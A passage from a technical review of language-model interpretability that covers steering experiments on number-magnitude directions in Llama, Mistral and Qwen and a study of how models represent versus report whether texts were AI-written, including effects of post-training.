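Cacioli found a similar contrast between layers when testing written quantities. The registered experiment used pairs of digits, which Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B compared almost perfectly, but the experiment did not meet its criterion in either model. Cacioli attributed this to the ease of the task and repeated the test with 200 harder pairs, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The table shows how much a push along the magnitude direction changed the probability of the answer, compared with pushes along ten random directions.

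| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 |

The distances between numbers looked most logarithmic in layers 23 and 22. Cacioli concludes that early layers take part in the comparison, while the layers with the clearest geometry do not, at least under this kind of intervention.

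The effects are small. Even at layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The paper is inconsistent about layer 23, where the effect is 0.001 in the table but 0.011 in the text. The text also gives 0.009 for random directions, which fits the ratio of 1.22. If the text is correct, the effect at layer 23 of Llama is as large as the one at layer 13 of Mistral, which Cacioli counts as evidence that the early layer is involved. Random pushes would also have been slightly more disruptive at layer 23 than at layer 5, so layer 23 was not simply insensitive.

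In Mistral, the ratios for the two layers are close (2.85 and 2.29), so the evidence for a contrast between early and late layers comes mainly from Llama. Ten random directions are also a weak control, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually misses those. A stricter test would draw the control directions from the axes with the largest variation, as a study of authorship judgments described below does.

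### Why a null result does not clear a layer

Suppose later layers depend on a hidden state h only through a weighted sum w · h. Adding αv to h changes this sum by α(w · v). If v is perpendicular to w, this change has no effect on later layers, even when the projection of h onto v tracks the size of the number perfectly. Finding no effect therefore rules out only the direction v, and the number may still be available to later layers through another direction in h.

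Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, ran into this problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They saved the hidden state at the first number of a prompt such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Then they ran the model on 3 and 10 and replaced only the part of the new state that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + [v · (h_saved − h)] × v

If v carries the number's size, the model should now treat the first number as larger. It did, and answered 3 rather than 60, so it must have used the changed state to choose a position and then copied the number at that position from the prompt.

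The researchers usually tried the leading principal component first, because it needs no training. At the first number in layer 13 it had too little effect, so they used an algorithm that adjusts the direction v to make the replacement change as many answers as possible. The resulting direction worked in 94 percent of new examples. Someone who tested only the principal component could have concluded that layer 13 plays no part in the comparison.

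Cacioli's own check on the magnitude direction, which also used the leading principal component, confirms only that the numbers lie in order along the main axis of variation. But the main axis at the first number was not the one Qwen used.

Searching for an effective direction can overfit. With only 16 examples, the algorithm found a direction that worked on all of them but on just 69 percent of new ones, so Hindupur and colleagues used 128. They also found that an attention head in layer 14 of 28 next copies the first number's size to the position of the second. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 then do much of the comparing, and by the end of layer 15 a single direction holds the result.

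If Llama works in a similar way, a push at layer 23 of 32 comes after the model has made the comparison. Cacioli would then be right that the late geometry plays no part in this comparison, but the reason would be that the comparison happens in earlier layers, and the geometry could still matter for other tasks. Cacioli does not say which token received the push. A late push at the number's own token would be the least likely to work, because later tokens would already have attended to the number.

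The Qwen experiment also used only pairs of numbers that had different first digits and differed by at least 10. A coarse scale was enough to compare these correctly, so the result can't show whether the model needs its finer code to compare 47 with 48. The experiment tested whether changing the direction is enough to change the answer, but not whether the model needs that direction. Without it, the model might still compare the numbers correctly by another route.

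A successful intervention also needs to be compared with rival explanations. Sasaki and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B questions about quantities with units. Replacing the part of the hidden state that represents overall magnitude changed the model's answers in the predicted way more often than chance. But replacing the parts that represent the difference between the written numbers and the difference between the units worked better at every layer they report, which weakens the evidence that the model compares overall magnitudes.

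### Separating representation from readout

A model can represent something clearly and still answer as if it did not, or as if the opposite were true. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this with categories, but the method also applies to quantities. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the assistants built from them, had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper article or textbook summary.

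A probe gives each text a score, and so does the model, through the log-odds of its two possible answers. Laubrock converts both to sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text. A general preference for one answer does not change the order of the texts, so it does not affect this d′.

The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was often near zero and sometimes negative. After post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), Qwen3-8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles. This means that in about 76 percent of pairs of one human and one AI text, the human text got more evidence for "AI", which no shift of the criterion can produce.

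The probes' success is unsurprising, because simple word counts separated the texts at least as well. The cues that distinguish AI writing differ between kinds of text, and a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. A model that used the same cues for every text could therefore do well on one set and worse than chance on another, so a negative d′ doesn't require the model to use a single "AI" direction with its sign reversed.

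Laubrock repeated the analysis with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the models had to judge true or false. The table shows some of the contrasts. For authorship, the probe column gives the range over all models. For the statements, 4.54 is the highest value the test could produce.

| Judgment | Model | Probe d′ | Answers before post-training | Answers after |
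|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human, newspaper | Qwen3-8B | 1.65 to 3.14 | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| AI or human, textbook | Gemma 3 12B | 2.36 to 3.73 | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training made the authorship judgments worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34, though the change varied widely between models and texts. It corrected the judgments of negated statements in models that had got them wrong. Before post-training, those models' answers may have followed a direction that does not reflect the word "not". A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" ranked negated ones in the wrong order in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, and in the right order after fine-tuning.

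The criterion should respond to information about how common each answer is. Laubrock told the models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal observer, the difference between these statements changes the log-odds of every text by the same amount:

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 = 2.77

The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, so they made too little use of the base rate. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. A shift of 10.93 multiplies the odds by about 56,000, when the correct factor is 16. The shift also depended on wording, and in Gemma 3 4B it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. Post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds overall, so part of their apparent overuse of the base rate reflects a change of scale.

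### Where post-training changes the answer

To find where the change happens, Laubrock copied hidden states between versions of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, had lowered Apertus's d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. Copying the base model's states for the text into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 made almost no difference (−0.11). Copying the base model's states for the question and answer cue, which came after the text, restored d′ to 0.41.

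This looks like a change in readout that leaves the representation of the text unchanged, but the result depends on the layer. In the lower half of Apertus, the states of the text carried part of the difference. The dependence on layer is clearest in OLMo 2 with negated statements, where copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12 and none from layer 20 onwards. Testing only layer 20 would have missed the change in how the model represents the statement.

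Laubrock also ran a training experiment with the controls that the probe-loss study lacks. Laubrock fine-tuned several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and also trained most of them on about 2,000 news texts. One group was trained to judge authorship using correct labels, another was trained to do so using random labels, and a third was trained to answer an unrelated question about the same texts.

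Training with correct labels raised d′ to 2.18 on the newspaper articles and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. With random labels or the unrelated question, d′ stayed between −0.19 and 0.03. On the chat messages, however, correct labels for news lowered d′ to −0.58. Probe results at the text tokens changed very little in any of the groups covered, so the training mainly altered how the models turned the information into an answer.

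The reversal on the chat messages let Laubrock test the probe's predictions for individual texts. Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the original base model and applied it unchanged to the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The first correlation stayed near 0.6 after accounting for classifiers based on words or letter sequences. Laubrock already knew that the chats were ranked in the wrong order overall, but the probe also predicted which chats the trained models would rate as most AI-like, including many written by people.
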